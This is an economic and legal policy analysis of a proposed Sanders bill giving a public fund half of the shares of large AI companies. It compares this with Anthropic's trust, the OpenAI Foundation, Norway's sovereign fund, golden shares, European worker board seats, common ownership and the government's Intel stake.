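This arrangement could become unstable if one of the trust's directors left and the trust and the fund could not agree on a successor, because the board might then have three directors from each side. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie before the sale of shares, but apparently only while he was a director. The bill has no rule for breaking a tie within a class of shares and would need one.

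Sanders might not gain much by fighting the trust, since Anthropic created it to protect the public's long-term interests. The better complaint is that the public has no part in choosing its members. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management.

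Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust will become more powerful if enough founders leave, because their Class F share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company.

Congress could copy the trust instead of taking half of Anthropic. A public body with a Class T share could elect one or two directors without taking any of the investors' money. That would not pay anyone $1,000, but Sanders considers board representation more important.

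### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to Delaware News' *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). The company restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions.

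Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of these shares. (Anthropic's Class N shares have no votes.) The Foundation also held 26 percent of OpenAI's ordinary equity when the restructuring closed.

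The Sanders bill would override the approval requirement and give the fund half of the Class N shares. If those shares vote as a class, the Foundation and the fund would tie, as at Anthropic, and the sitting directors would stay. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors, but they need two-thirds of the votes and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). A fund with half of those votes would need a third of the remaining votes to dismiss a director, and it still could not name the replacement without the Foundation. The tax would also cut the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to 13, although that money is already meant for charity.

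The power Sanders wants most is the power to stop the release of a model, which does not come with any class of OpenAI shares. A safety committee of the Foundation holds this power under an agreement with the company, and can use it even if a model falls within the company's own risk limits. The fund could own half of every class of shares and still have no seat on the committee.

The bill might weaken one of OpenAI's safety rules. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to make sure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and not what shareholders would earn. The bill overrides conflicting duties in a company's charter, so the fund's representatives could weigh jobs and financial solvency in the same decisions.

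OpenAI's experience is also a warning about relying on formal control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original restructuring, complains that the boards of the Foundation and the company have almost the same members. If those members are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors gives it little real control. The coalition also worries that a contract giving the Foundation extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years could make the Foundation favor speed over caution. A public fund that had promised everyone $1,000 a year would face a similar temptation.

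### How Norway votes and sells

Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds small stakes, but other investors can take its view into account because it publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting, with an explanation when it opposes the board. It votes at more than 11,000 meetings a year. The Sanders bill would require publication only after the meeting, too late for other investors to consider the votes when casting their own.

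The fund votes with company boards on about 95 percent of resolutions, and it often loses when it opposes them. In November 2025, it announced that it would vote against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. The fund owned just over 1 percent of Tesla, and the package passed with more than 75 percent of the votes. A 5 percent stake in an AI company would probably have about as little influence against a popular founder.

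Norway's fund can also sell its shares in a company. An independent Council on Ethics recommends which companies to exclude, for reasons such as making certain weapons, severely damaging the environment or contributing to serious human rights violations, and the central bank decides. In August 2025, the fund announced that it had excluded the American company Caterpillar because the Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The US State Department objected to the exclusion.

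In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions of companies from the fund while a committee reviewed the ethical rules. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell technology to the Israeli government. Those companies make up so much of the world's stock markets that the fund could not have tracked the markets closely without them. The rules had caused less trouble while they applied mostly to smaller companies.

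The Sanders fund would have this problem from the start, since it would own shares only in AI companies, and a few would make up most of its value. If the bill bans sales, the fund could not exclude any company. If it allows them, selling half of OpenAI over a safety dispute would sharply lower the share price and end the public's influence over the company.

### Golden shares

Avi-Yonah sees the chance to regulate AI companies as the main benefit of a public stake, but argues that ordinary shares are the wrong tool for regulating them. He would instead give the government a golden share in each leading company. A golden share can carry a veto over specific important decisions, such as releasing a model above a certain capability or selling the company to a foreign buyer.

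The US government obtained a golden share in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for about $15 billion. The share lets the president appoint one director, and US Steel needs his consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut Nippon's promised investment, or close certain plants.

The share seems to have changed a decision within three months. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped it. A government with half of the ordinary shares might have needed months to elect directors who would stop the plan.

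One case is limited evidence, and it also shows the danger of a veto. The veto kept running a plant that its owner wanted to idle, and officials did not have to publish a vote or weigh any stated goals. An AI company that needed the president's consent to release a model would have strong reasons to please him on other matters. European courts would probably uphold such a veto only if the law limited it as narrowly as Belgium's veto over gas companies.

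China has combined special rights with tiny stakes. Since 2020, state-linked funds and companies have bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of technology companies including Weibo, a social network, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In both cases, the stake came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. ByteDance has said its subsidiary holds licenses for some of its video and news services in China.

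It is hard to tell how much difference these stakes have made, because the Chinese government has many other ways to influence companies. Regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba 18 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, and a state-backed fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary only around the start of 2023, so the government did not need shares to discipline the company. The stakes may still give officials earlier information and a say in routine decisions about content, but outsiders can't easily observe this.

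These cases suggest that the rights attached to a share matter more than the number of shares. A 1 percent stake with a board seat can carry more influence than 5 percent of Anthropic's Class A stock. However, a golden share brings in no money, so it would have to accompany some other way of sharing AI profits.

### Letting citizens decide

Under the Sanders bill, people would own the fund only through their government and would have no vote on what it did. *Citizen Capitalism* proposed a Universal Fund in which the citizens who registered would have a say in how the fund voted.

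Turnout would be a problem. Broadridge, which processes most shareholder votes in the United States, has found that individuals vote about 30 percent of their shares, compared with about 80 percent for institutions. Those individuals chose their investments and have their own money at risk. Someone with one 342-millionth of a public fund would have even less reason to study a proposed merger before voting on it.

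The outcome also depends on how the fund converts citizens' votes into its own. Suppose the fund holds 50 of a company's 100 votes, and citizens oppose a merger by 60 to 40 percent. If the fund follows the majority, it casts all 50 votes against the merger and blocks it. If it divides its votes in proportion to the citizens' votes, it casts 30 against and 20 in favor, and the merger passes if private owners add 31 votes in favor. Dividing the votes represents the minority fairly but gives up most of the power of a large block. The fund keeps that power if it follows the majority, but a small, motivated group can then decide the vote when few others take part.

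Investors have tried simpler versions. BlackRock and Vanguard, which manage index funds, now let some of their investors choose from a short list of voting policies, such as following the board's advice or giving more weight to the environment. In 2018, a Dutch pension fund for retail workers let members vote on whether it should press companies harder on sustainability. The economists Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets found that about two-thirds of those who voted were in favor, including many who expected lower returns. Both examples suggest that people can sensibly choose general principles, even if they will not follow thousands of separate votes.

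The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have proposed assemblies of randomly selected investors. A few hundred people would hear from experts, discuss the issues and write the guidelines that a fund then follows. Random selection avoids the bias toward people with strong opinions and free time. For the Sanders fund, an assembly could rank the five goals, which the bill does not do. People could then judge the Commission's votes against that ranking.

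AI companies have already held similar discussions, but without giving up any power. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, but Meta could ignore the results. A fund with half the votes could promise to follow an assembly's guidelines, and Congress could make the promise binding.

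Neither a mass vote nor an assembly could handle the decisions that matter most for safety. A board may have only a few days to decide whether to release a model, using confidential test results that it can't share with hundreds of people. Citizens could tell the fund's directors in advance how cautious to be, but the directors would have to apply those instructions themselves.

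## What board seats for workers and governments have done

Under the Sanders bill, the public fund could elect at least half of the directors of each large AI company, and those directors could put public goals ahead of profit. The closest evidence on how such boards behave comes from Europe, where employees elect some of the directors at many companies. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) reports that employees had a legal right to board seats in Norway and in 18 of the 28 countries then in the European Union.

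### How German codetermination works

A German stock corporation has an executive board, which runs the company day to day, and a supervisory board. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives, sets their pay, and approves the largest decisions. Many company charters set an amount above which an investment needs the supervisory board's consent (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, *Labor in the Boardroom*, 2019).

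In companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, the employees elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger companies they elect half, but the shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). If a board of 12 splits evenly, the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, votes a second time and the shareholders win 7 to 6. Electing half of the board therefore gives employees noticeably less than half of the power, especially since at least one of their seats goes to a senior manager, who may side with the executives.

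The exception is coal, steel and mining. Since 1951, employees in those industries have elected half of the board in companies with more than 1,000 workers, and shareholders have had no casting vote. No other industry in Europe has this rule, which goes back to the Allied occupation, when the occupying powers wanted to limit the influence of industrialists who had worked with the Nazis.

German employees can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees. The council has a say over working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissals. About 40 percent of German workers have one. A director elected by the staff of an American AI company would not have a works council to support her.

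### The argument about investment

In 1979, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employees with power over a company would start "eating it up". Investors would stop providing capital, and employment and wages would eventually fall. The mechanism behind this prediction is called hold-up.

Suppose a machine costs 100, will bring in 120, and could be resold for 40 once installed. After buying it, the owners can walk away with only 40, so the employees can bargain over the other 80 of the 120. If the employees get a fifth of that 80, they take 16, and the owners are left with 104 and still buy the machine. If the employees get 30 percent, they take 24. That would leave the owners with 96, less than the machine costs, so they don't buy it and the employees get nothing.

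In general, if a machine costs c and has a resale value of c′, and employees capture a fraction φ of the surplus, the machine must bring in at least

(c − φc′)/(1 − φ)

When nothing can be resold, the hurdle becomes c/(1 − φ). A half-trained AI model is close to this case because it is worth little to anyone but its developer. The Sanders bill's matching rule produces the same hurdle for projects that a company pays for by issuing new shares, with the fund's fraction in place of φ.

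Supporters of codetermination reply that hold-up can hurt employees too. An engineer who spends years learning one company's systems relies on an unwritten promise of later raises, and she can more easily trust that promise if her colleagues sit on the board. Employee directors may also tell managers about problems they would otherwise learn about late or not at all.

Jensen and Meckling countered that if board seats for employees made companies more productive, owners would offer them voluntarily, which they hardly ever do. But owners may refuse a change that makes the company more valuable as a whole. If total income would rise from 100 to 110 while the owners' part fell from 60 to 55, the owners would be right to refuse, even though everyone together would be better off. Theory doesn't settle whether board seats help, so this section looks at what happened when governments required them.

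### A discount on the stock market

Share prices offer some evidence against codetermination. Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that German companies where employees held half of the supervisory board seats traded at a 31 percent discount to companies where employees held a third. An earlier version of the paper, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000), put the discount at 26 percent.

The study started from the 250 largest listed non-financial companies between 1989 and 1993 and compared each company's stock market value with the value of its equity in the accounts. With a 26 percent discount, a company that investors would otherwise value at 2 billion marks would be worth 1.48 billion.

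The law gives employees half of the seats only in larger companies, so the discount could come from size. Gorton and Schmid used a flexible curve to estimate as much of the difference in value as size could account for, then compared what was left. The discount appeared in each of the five years and remained when they measured size by sales or by number of employees. The comparison is careful, but the companies may still differ in ways nobody measured.

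The years are also unusual because East and West Germany reunited in 1990, and cheap labor suddenly became available in the east. If employee directors resisted layoffs or wage cuts, doing so would have cost shareholders the most in those years.

It is less clear where the lost value went. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gorton and Schmid found no significant effect on average pay when employees went from a third of the seats to half. Employees may instead have used their seats to protect jobs, which investors would dislike because the company could not shrink in a bad year.

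Studies published before Gorton and Schmid's are too small to support firm conclusions. One compared 68 companies in 1975 and 1983, before and after the law that gave employees half of the seats, and found that productivity had fallen by about 20 percent. Another study of 42 companies found that productivity was higher where workers took more part in decisions.

### Companies founded just before and just after August 1994

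A later change in German law came much closer to an experiment. Until August 1994, nearly every stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, even if it had only 20 employees. Parliament then abolished the rule for new companies with fewer than about 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. A company that registered on August 9 still has employee directors, while one that registered a few days later may have none.

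The cutoff was a last-minute compromise between the governing parties and the opposition, so founders had little chance to plan around it. Jäger and colleagues found no jump in registrations after the date and no sign that founders had switched to another legal form. The law did change who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29 percent of the seats in those registered before the cutoff and about 3 percent in those registered after it.

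The study compared companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it made the same comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

- Wages were about the same. Once they took account of who worked where, companies with employee directors paid between 0.4 and 2.3 percent more, and the simpler comparisons rule out a gain above roughly 4 percent.
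- The labor share, which is the part of a company's value added that goes to its workers, was about 3 percentage points lower with employee directors. The margin of error is large enough that the true difference could easily be zero.
- Buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker were higher by something like 55 to 80 percent. That is an implausibly large number with a very wide margin of error, and the true effect may be close to nothing.

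The last result matters most for the hold-up argument. These figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse in investment that Jensen and Meckling predicted, though they are not enough to conclude that employee directors nearly double a company's capital. Employees also did not capture a larger part of their company's success. In both groups, a company with 10 percent more value added per worker paid less than 1 percent higher wages.

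Most of these companies were small. Fewer than 7 percent of the younger ones reached 500 employees, and many were not listed on any exchange, so the study has no data on dividends.

### Norway, Finland and France

The Norwegian study shows why simple comparisons mislead. Blandhol and her coauthors used records that tracked about 1.5 million workers from job to job between 2004 and 2014. Workers who moved to a company with employee directors gained about 4 percent in pay compared with colleagues who moved elsewhere. Their pay was also safer. When a company's value added fell by 10 percent, wages fell by 0.2 percent at companies with employee directors and 0.9 percent at those without.

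Norwegian companies with employee directors pay better and more steadily, but they are also larger and more unionized, and such companies pay better and more steadily anyway. After Blandhol and colleagues took account of size and union membership, the advantage disappeared. Norwegian workers gain the right to board seats when their company reaches a certain size. The number of companies with employee directors jumps at that size, but wages do not. Pay also did not change in the years after a company first seated an employee director. Norwegian companies have a single board, as American ones do, so the German results apparently do not come only from Germany's two-board system.

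In Finland, the effects were small but mostly good. A 1991 law gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees and let each company negotiate the form. If the two sides could not agree, workers could claim 20 percent of the seats on a board or management group of the company's choosing. Most settled for an advisory council. Even workers who got seats had no say in choosing or paying the managers, or in matters such as strikes.

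Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below the threshold before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7 percent in the companies the law covered. The number of people who lost their jobs and did not go straight to another fell by about 14 percent, while Finland was in a deep recession. Workers did not become noticeably less likely to quit. The representatives they surveyed did not think they had direct power over decisions and saw their job as passing on information. If they are right, the gain came from managers and workers knowing more about each other's problems.

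French unions and employers get along much worse, which makes France a useful test. A 2015 law required companies with at least 1,000 employees to appoint one employee director, or two if the board had 12 or more members. Mina and colleagues compared companies just above and just below that size and found no clear effect on wages or the labor share. The use of temporary contracts did fall at companies above the threshold, by 1 to 2 percentage points in most estimates, from about 5 percent. The law did not reduce productivity or profits.

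Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, also found that French employee directors had limited access to the board committees where the work was done, and that they made no measurable difference to company performance. They seem to have mattered more when they sat on the committee that sets executives' pay. According to Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux (2025), in *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability*, companies with employee directors were more likely to tie that pay to social and environmental goals, especially if one of those directors sat on the pay committee.

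### Why the early and later findings differ

Methods have improved since the 31 percent discount was estimated, but it would be too strong to say that they overturned it. The Norwegian result is a good reason to distrust any comparison that ignores how companies came to have employee directors. Scarpino's *Economic Democracy at Work* finds a higher labor share in German companies with employee directors in 2023 and 2024. The same caution applies to this finding because the paper also compares companies that differ in other ways.

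But Gorton and Schmid studied what happens when employees' share of board seats rises from a third to half in large listed companies, while the later papers mostly study a rise from nothing to a third or less, often in much smaller companies. It may be harmless to give employees the first few seats but expensive to give them the last few. German employers seem to have thought so. They fought hard against the 1976 law that gave employees half of the seats in large companies, whereas companies under the one-third rule generally told researchers that they accepted it.

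The studies also measured different outcomes. A share price reflects everything investors expect, while the later studies looked mainly at wages, capital and output. A company's capital can rise while its share price falls. Jäger and colleagues raise the possibility that employee directors may help managers enlarge their companies by spending money on factories instead of paying it to shareholders as dividends. They found no fall in profits that would point to this, but they could not rule it out because they had no data on dividends.

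Giving workers a third of the seats, then, probably does little harm and little good. The effect of giving them half, with a casting vote for shareholders, is still unsettled. Evidence on whole economies does not help much. Jäger and Schoefer describe a comparison of ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019 that found no significant effect on wages, productivity or growth, but the margins of error were wide. They also list the effect on innovation as an open question, which may be the most important one for an AI company.

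### Why this says little about a public half

The small effects were found mostly on boards where shareholders could always outvote employees. *What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review of the evidence by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), gives this as one of its main explanations. The rules work out as follows on a board of 12.

| Rule | Seats for employees or the public | Seats for other shareholders | Who wins if the two sides disagree |
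|---|---|---|---|
| German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees | 4 | 8 | The shareholders |
| German companies with more than 2,000 | 6 | 6 | The shareholders, by the chair's second vote |
| German coal, steel and mining | 6 | 6 | Neither side alone |
| Sanders bill, if the fund fills half of the seats | 6 | 6 | Neither side, so the motion fails |

German coal and steel are the closest match for the Sanders bill, but researchers know the least about them. One study of the 1951 law found that it raised wages by about 6 percent compared with other industries, and according to Gorton and Schmid the increase occurred in steel but not in coal mining. The study used industry-wide averages from a period when steel and the rest of the German economy were booming, so it is weak evidence for any prediction about AI companies.

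Even full parity in coal and steel gives employees less power than the fund would have. Their board seats come without shares, so the private owners still elect the other half of the board, approve mergers and change the charter. A fund with half of the shares would also vote on all of these matters, and could often elect more than half of the directors.

Employee directors and public directors would also want different things. An employee director whose company fails loses her job, and so do the people who voted for her. That may be why German employee directors tend to push for long-term investment in existing plants. A public director would not depend on any one company, so she could more easily give up a company's profits to protect jobs elsewhere.

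The European evidence is more useful on whether board seats improve access to information. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that an owner can see inside a company and act before something goes wrong, while a regulator often reacts afterwards. Finland's experience offers some support for this, since companies there seem to have gained from better information without giving up control. It also suggests that the public might get much of the benefit from one or two directors rather than half of the board.

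Judging by the French experience, those directors must also sit on the important committees. At OpenAI, for example, the public would need a seat on the Foundation's safety committee.

### Volkswagen and other companies with a public owner

Volkswagen is large enough that its employees elect half of the supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony holds about 20 percent of the shareholder votes, enough to block major shareholder decisions. This veto power gives the other shareholders a reason to keep the state satisfied, including when they choose directors.

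Employee and government board seats can have more influence together than either has alone. On a supervisory board of 20, employees might hold ten seats and a state with a fifth of the shareholder votes might hold two of the other ten. If the state's directors side with the employees, they win by 12 to 8 and the chair's second vote isn't needed. If they side with the private owners, the board splits evenly and the chair's second vote decides for the owners. A government with a minority stake can therefore decide whether the shareholders or the workforce prevail.

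A state government has its own reasons to side with workers at local plants, because they vote in state elections and people who might have worked at a new plant elsewhere do not. A state that owns shares may therefore protect local jobs even if that means fewer jobs elsewhere. The Commission could face similar pressure, because a Senate majority leader who chooses candidates for it would not want an AI company to close a large data center in his or her own state.

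Gorton and Schmid also found that companies in which German governments held votes had lower stock market values. The governments' votes may not have caused this, because governments often hold on to companies that are already struggling or that provide something unprofitable that voters want.

France has a long history of putting employees on the boards of state-owned companies. It nationalized companies such as Renault in 1944 and 1945 and reserved a third of their board seats for employees. A 1983 law extended employee seats to every company in which the state had a majority. When governments began selling these companies, a 1994 law made the buyers keep the employee directors.

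Mina and colleagues report that about 160 French companies had an employee director in 2007, and that 39 percent of them were in the private sector. Of those private companies, 87 percent had once belonged to the state. In roughly 54 companies, then, employees still had board seats after the public's shares were gone. Sweden's wage-earner funds, by contrast, lost their influence along with their shares. Board seats required by company law seem easier to keep than shares that a new government can sell, perhaps because a government can raise money by selling shares but not by abolishing seats.

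### Elizabeth Warren's bill

American employees have no right to elect directors. In 2018, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed the *Accountable Capitalism Act*, which would have let employees elect 40 percent of the board in companies with revenue of more than $1 billion. A similar bill from the same year, the *Reward Work Act*, would have let them elect a third. Neither became law, although Warren's idea came up again during the 2020 Democratic primary. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Boardroom* notes that Clean Slate for Worker Power, a project at Harvard Law School, also wants the law to put workers on boards.

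The European evidence suggests that Warren's bill would have had smaller effects than commentators implied when they described it as "saving capitalism" or as "utterly bonkers". On a board of ten, employees would have had four seats and shareholders six, so the shareholders would still have won any vote on which they agreed.

Jäger and colleagues are more cautious about predicting what would happen in the United States. If codetermination does little in Europe because minority seats carry little power, it would do little in America too. But European managers also often consult their workers without a legal duty to, and strong unions and labor laws already protect those workers. If that is why the effects are small, board seats might change more, for better or worse, in a country with less consultation and protection. Later results from France favor the first explanation, since the effects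 were small there even though relations between unions and employers are hostile. However, France is only a mild test because workers got just one or two seats.

American unions have not always wanted board seats. In the 1970s, the union leader Lane Kirkland dismissed codetermination, which gives workers seats on company boards, as "reshuffling the chairs in the boardroom" and preferred to bargain from outside. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects unions, also tightly limits how employers and workers can run a company together, so Congress would probably have to amend it to allow codetermination.

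As a response to AI, Warren's approach has one clear advantage over a fund that owns only AI companies: it covers every large company, including a bank that replaces half of its clerks with software. The clerks could elect directors who argued for retraining or a slower change, and evidence from Finland and France suggests that employee directors help most with job security. But the clerks would have to act early, because those who had already lost their jobs could not vote, and board seats would not pay them anything.

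Employee directors would probably do less for the public at AI companies, because many of the engineers and researchers who would elect them own shares and gain when the company grows. But these employees would know more about a model's safety problems than any outsider, and it would be useful if they could report those problems to a director whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

If Congress passed both bills, employees would elect four directors on a board of ten and shareholders would elect six. If the public fund filled half of the shareholders' seats, there would be three public directors and three private ones. This would avoid the deadlock of a half-public board, because any two of the three groups could outvote the third. But the Sanders bill would require the Commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. If it won all six shareholder seats, the private investors who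 own the other half of the company would have nobody on the board.

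## When the government is both owner and regulator

A public director would work for the same government that writes safety rules for AI, brings antitrust cases and controls chip exports. Each of these actions can raise or lower the value of the public fund's shares.

### What a strict rule would cost the public

Suppose regulators want to require a $3 trillion AI company to test its models longer before release, and investors expect the rule to cut the company's value by 10 percent, or $300 billion. The government would lose $15 billion if it owned 5 percent of the company and $150 billion if it owned 50 percent.

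Under the Sanders bill's payout limit of 5 percent a year, a $150 billion loss to the fund would cut the yearly payment by about $22 a person. If the rule applied to every AI company and reduced the fund from $7 trillion to $6.3 trillion, the payment would fall from $1,023 to $921. The rule might well be worth more than $100 to each person. But politicians facing an election would have a reason to weaken or delay it, because everyone would notice the smaller check and nobody could identify an accident the rule had prevented.

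The government already has a financial interest of this kind, because it taxes profits. If a company pays 21 percent of its profits in tax, shareholders keep 79 percent. A rule that costs shareholders $300 billion therefore also costs the government about $80 billion in future tax (300 × 21/79).

| Public stake | Loss on the shares | Loss of future tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 billion | $80 billion |
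| 5% | $15 billion | $80 billion | $95 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion | $80 billion | $230 billion |

A 5 percent stake is unlikely to corrupt regulators who are honest today, because it adds less than a fifth to what the government already stands to lose. A 50 percent stake would nearly triple that loss. The table probably understates the difference a stake makes, because AI labs with large past losses will pay less tax than it assumes, and officials can watch a share price every day but can't see tax revenue from the 2040s.

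The temptation also depends on how many companies the government owns shares in. If it owns part of only one chipmaker, it gains from rules that hurt that company's rivals. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the Biden administration's chip subsidies, asked whether officials with Intel shares would set policy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders" (quoted in Avi-Yonah). If the government owns half of every large AI company, it has little reason to favor one over another, but it loses money whenever a rule or an antitrust case lowers profits across the industry.

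Public ownership could also bias government purchasing toward companies the fund partly owns. Suppose an AI company half-owned by the fund bids $100 million for a federal contract, including $30 million in profit. The fund's half of the profit is $15 million, so the contract's net cost to the public is $85 million. A start-up too small to owe the tax could offer the same service for $90 million and still look more expensive. The American Action Forum's *AI* warns of such an advantage in government contracts, and that companies would use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

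The United States government has had this conflict in offshore oil, even without owning shares in the oil companies. Until 2010, one agency, the Minerals Management Service, collected royalties on oil from federal waters and enforced the safety rules for drilling there. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department then split up the agency so that the officials who inspected the rigs would no longer be the ones who collected the money. A presidential commission later concluded that the agency had come to put revenue ahead of safety.

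### Whether an owner sees more than a regulator

The best argument for combining the two roles is Bearer-Friend and Polcz's point that an owner can act before something goes wrong. A director sees a company's budgets, plans and test results while a product is still in development.

Access to a company's internal records is an argument for board seats rather than shares. Directors of a Delaware corporation have broad access to its records, whereas an ordinary shareholder has to give a proper reason for asking and receives much less. But the government can get access without a board seat. Federal examiners work all year in the offices of the largest American banks and read their internal records, although the government owns no part of those banks. If the examiners find a problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it, while a lone public director could only try to persuade the rest of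 the board.

A public director also might not be allowed to tell regulators what she had learned, because directors normally have to keep company information confidential. The Sanders bill protects the fund's representatives when they advance public safety, which might cover a private warning to a regulator, but the Senate text doesn't say so. Unless Congress settles this, regulators might never get the information.

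Ownership would also make it harder for politicians to avoid blame. Avi-Yonah notes that shareholders are generally not liable for the harm a company does, but that voters may still blame a government that owned part of the company and failed to prevent the harm. He thinks this could put politicians off investing. Once they had invested, the risk of blame might make them more careful or give them a reason to hide a problem.

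### One owner in every rival company

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor owns shares in competing companies. Suppose OpenAI could win customers from Anthropic by cutting its prices, which would raise OpenAI's profit by $10 million and lower Anthropic's by $14 million. Someone who owns shares only in OpenAI would want the price cut. A fund that owns half of each company would gain $5 million and lose $7 million, so it would prefer that OpenAI not cut its prices.

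More generally, an investor with a fraction a of one company and b of its rival gains

a × G − b × L

where G is the first company's gain and L is the rival's loss. If a and b are equal, the investor wants the price cut only when G is larger than L, which is also what a monopolist who owned both companies would want. The fund wouldn't need to arrange a secret agreement. It could just elect directors who disliked price wars.

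Researchers disagree about how much this happens. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied American airlines, whose largest shareholders often include the same investment companies. They estimated that common ownership had raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) studied the same industry and found no such effect. They argued that the earlier result came from the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that makers of breakfast cereal set prices as if they ignored their shareholders' stakes in rivals.

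Much of the doubt is about how an index fund could affect prices when it owns a few percent of a company's shares and rarely discusses prices with managers. That doubt would not apply to the Sanders fund, which would have half of the votes and its own directors at each company.

Unlike an investment company, the fund would have a reason to want low prices, because its beneficiaries also buy AI. If AI companies charged Americans an extra $100, the fund would gain at most $50, so the public would lose overall. "Fair competition" is also one of the Commission's five goals. But many customers are abroad, and charging them more would benefit the American public.

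People who worry about AI safety might welcome weaker competition. A lab that delays a model for testing may lose customers to a rival, but a fund that owned half of both labs would lose little. But weaker competition would also raise prices, and it would be hard to get slower releases without higher prices.

The American Action Forum points to section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that bars anyone from serving as a director of two competing companies. The Sanders bill does not clearly override it, so the Commission would have to send different people to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum replies that they would still represent the same owner. This is right, but the Forum goes too far in calling common ownership "generally illegal", because index funds legally own large stakes in most of America's competing companies.

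The bill's ban on coordinating competitors would do little about any of this. It applies to how the Commission uses its votes and governance rights but doesn't mention information. OpenAI's public director could tell the Commission's staff about a planned price cut, and they could pass the news to Anthropic's public director. The bill also sets no penalty for breaking the ban and does not say who could go to court to enforce it.

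Ordinary antitrust law may not restrain the Commission. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could sue the Postal Service under the antitrust laws because it was part of the federal government. A court would probably treat the Commission the same way, since it would be part of the Treasury. Private companies that fixed prices could still be liable.

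Congress could do better by dividing the shares among several funds with separate boards. If one fund owned half of OpenAI and another owned half of Anthropic, each board would want its own company to beat the other. The Treasury could still pool the income and pay everyone the same amount.

### Intel

The government's largest recent shareholding, a 10 percent stake in Intel, began with grants the company had already been awarded. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the Biden administration had promised Intel up to $11 billion. Intel had received roughly $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the remaining payments in March 2025. In August, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House to defend himself, and Trump later said he had asked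 Tan for 10 percent of the company at that meeting.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, describes the deal of August 22, 2025. The government agreed to release $8.9 billion, of which $3.2 billion was for a program called Secure Enclave. Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47, below the market price.

The government must vote its Intel shares for the board's candidates and proposals, except in a few cases where it can vote freely, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. The shares therefore give the public almost no say and make Intel's directors harder to replace. If the owners of the other 90 percent vote 80 percent of their shares, rival candidates need about 57 percent of those votes to win instead of half.

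The deal does include one strong restriction on Intel. If the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for customers, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At Intel's closing price of $57.40 in late November 2026, that right would be worth about $9 billion, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. Winston Ma, a former manager at China's sovereign wealth fund, argues in the CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) that the government's stake keeps Intel from abandoning manufacturing to focus on chip design.

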